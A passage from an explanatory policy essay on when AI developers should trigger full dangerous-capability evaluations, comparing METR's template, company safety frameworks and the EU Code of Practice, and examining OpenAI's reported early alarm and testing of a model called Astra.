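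Developers can combine several triggers by keeping a running total of how much of the margin they have used. Suppose the last full elicitation put a model 40-fold below the threshold. Since then, training has doubled its effective compute, and a new scaffold has added another factor of 2.5. Multiplying these gains by the margin of ten gives 50, which is more than 40, so the developer should test again now. If the developer counted only training, the total would be 20 and they would wait. The gains from different techniques may overlap, in which case multiplying them overstates the total, but that error leads to testing too early rather than too late. Estimating the 40-fold distance is harder. It requires a scaling law, which METR's template calls for, that shows how performance on the dangerous task itself changes with compute and elicitation effort.

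### When a weak test is enough

METR wrote its template for developers far behind the leading models, who have an easier problem. The developer fills in two sets of benchmark limits. One set covers general knowledge, mathematics and programming, with limits below the best results of early 2024. The other covers dangerous subjects, with limits well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from that time. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%.

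Cheap checks are sufficient as long as a model stays below every limit and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, stricter measures apply and the developer must begin full elicitation, which may include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks. The developer then repeats the process for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months to account for better methods. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute would only triple in six months, so the six-month limit would come first, whereas at 81-fold annual growth the fourfold compute limit would come first.

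METR also has developers publish two scores for each dangerous capability. The first is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability, and it works as an alarm level. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. Outsiders can judge from the difference between the two scores whether the safety margin is large enough.

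A developer can start with simple tests because an error in elicitation matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 70 and full elicitation could add at most 30 points to a model's score on a simple test. A model that scores 10 on the simple test would stay below 70 whether the true gap is 5 points or 30, so full elicitation wouldn't change the decision. A model that scores 45 could fall on either side of 70, depending on the gap. The developer therefore needs to run full elicitation before the simple score reaches 40, and early enough to allow for growth between checks.

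Elicitation may be able to add more than 30 points. If gaps can be as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 66 points on security tasks, very few scores are low enough to safely skip full elicitation. METR's template reduces the risk of a large gap by requiring some elicitation during the initial check. A developer that uses agent benchmarks has to try several scaffolds, train the model to use tools and read the records for simple failures. This leaves less for later elicitation to add, but the initial check takes more work.

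A developer also can't tell from a score of zero how far a model is from the threshold. General benchmarks help because even a weak model gets a measurable score on them, but they help less when a model has been trained heavily on one dangerous subject. The template's condition on training data covers chemistry and biology but not hacking, so a developer that trained a model on thousands of recorded cyberattacks would depend on a cybersecurity benchmark to notice any increase in the model's hacking ability.

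Limits defined by the leading models also go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, so staying behind the frontier was more reassuring then. The company has since classed Astra as Critical. A developer that kept raising its limits to stay just behind the newest models could cross a dangerous level without running the full tests. It would be safer to tie the limits to the strongest models that someone has fully elicited and found to be below the threshold.

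Another objection is that a company may put off the full test when the time comes, because by then it has a valuable model it wants to release. METR's template makes this harder. The developer regularly gives an outside auditor its latest scores and estimates of when its models will reach the limits, and it has to halt frontier development if it can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting the full process.

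### Company and EU rules

The first company policies relied heavily on compute and time as triggers for testing. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions leave more to the companies' judgment.

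OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, dated April 15, 2025) ties testing mainly to deployment. OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, on agents that substantially extend the frontier, and on existing models after a major change such as the release of their weights. These tests use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, so they are closer to full elicitation than most cheap checks. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.

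The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or recommend a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. A high score on the automated tests therefore doesn't automatically trigger a deep dive. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. These could catch misses as random audits would, but the framework sets no interval for them and doesn't require models to be chosen at random.

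Advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so OpenAI now releases models more often, which is one reason for using automated tests. The same advances make any trigger based on pretraining compute less reliable.

The framework gives OpenAI more discretion over models that are still in training. OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, nobody runs the test that would correct it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment.

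The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, separates lighter tests from a full risk assessment. Companies choose the trigger points for the lighter tests, and can define them by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 28, 2026) describes how the company applies the Code and gives two examples of trigger points: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The lighter tests help determine whether the model needs more safeguards or an updated safety report. The framework commits OpenAI to very little, however, because it says only that the company "may from time to time" run these tests.

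Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception is hard to apply without testing the model with new scaffolds, because these can greatly increase what people can do with it even if its weights stay the same.

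Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) defines dangerous capabilities without specifying the tests that would detect them. Anthropic says it can't yet give these details in advance, and its recommendations for the industry instead ask developers to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. This is a large change from the first version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version specified the safeguards required at each capability level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

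One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on the speed of progress. A model crosses it if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice a baseline rate, and automated research is a plausible cause. The baseline is the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This trigger responds to better algorithms as well as larger runs. But a developer needs several measurements to establish a rate, so unless the developer correctly forecasts the acceleration, the trigger will come after progress has sped up. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

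Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is closer to the margin calculation above. It uses an "alert threshold" to flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The threshold covers growth between checks, but the developer still has to allow separately for elicitation methods not yet discovered.

Flexible rules let a company respond to changes that a rule based on a compute multiple would miss, such as the arrival of reasoning models. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has broken a promise to test at an appropriate time. A company could keep most of the flexibility by setting maximum intervals between tests, in both effective compute and time, and using its judgment only to test earlier.

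### What OpenAI published about Astra

OpenAI announced an early alarm for Astra in August 2026 and confirmed it 25 days later. It released the model on September 3 along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

The fuller assessment combined automated benchmarks with expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

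A perfect benchmark score is a good reason to run more tests, but it can't show how far above the threshold a model is, and the same benchmark can't detect any improvement in the next model. A developer that uses benchmark scores to trigger full elicitation therefore has to keep replacing the benchmark questions with harder ones.

We can't tell from these announcements how well the early tests predicted the later results. The August announcement gives no scores and doesn't identify the checkpoint. The September announcement compares Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than with Astra's own earlier results. Its benchmark scores come from a version with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work than the standard product, but OpenAI doesn't explain how strongly it had elicited the model in August. The case shows that an early alarm can be right, but not how large the elicitation gap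 was or whether testing an earlier checkpoint would have raised the alarm sooner.

A developer could provide this evidence by saving the checkpoint that triggered the alarm and running both the quick test and full elicitation on it and on the final model. Suppose the early checkpoint scores 40 on the quick test and 62 after full elicitation, and the final model scores 48 and 75. The gap between the two scores grew from 22 to 27 points because further training added 13 points to the elicited score but only 8 to the quick one. If the developer had only the early quick score of 40 and the final elicited score of 75, it couldn't tell how much of the 35-point difference came from elicitation and how much from training.

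OpenAI tightened security without waiting for the full results, and the Frontier Governance Framework describes earlier cases in which the company treated a model as above a threshold without direct evidence that it had crossed it. If an alarm triggers safeguards immediately, a slow assessment is less dangerous and may even become unnecessary. OpenAI's rules require new testing only when a model might reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't cover, so a developer that already protects its models as High can reserve full elicitation for testing whether they have reached Critical.
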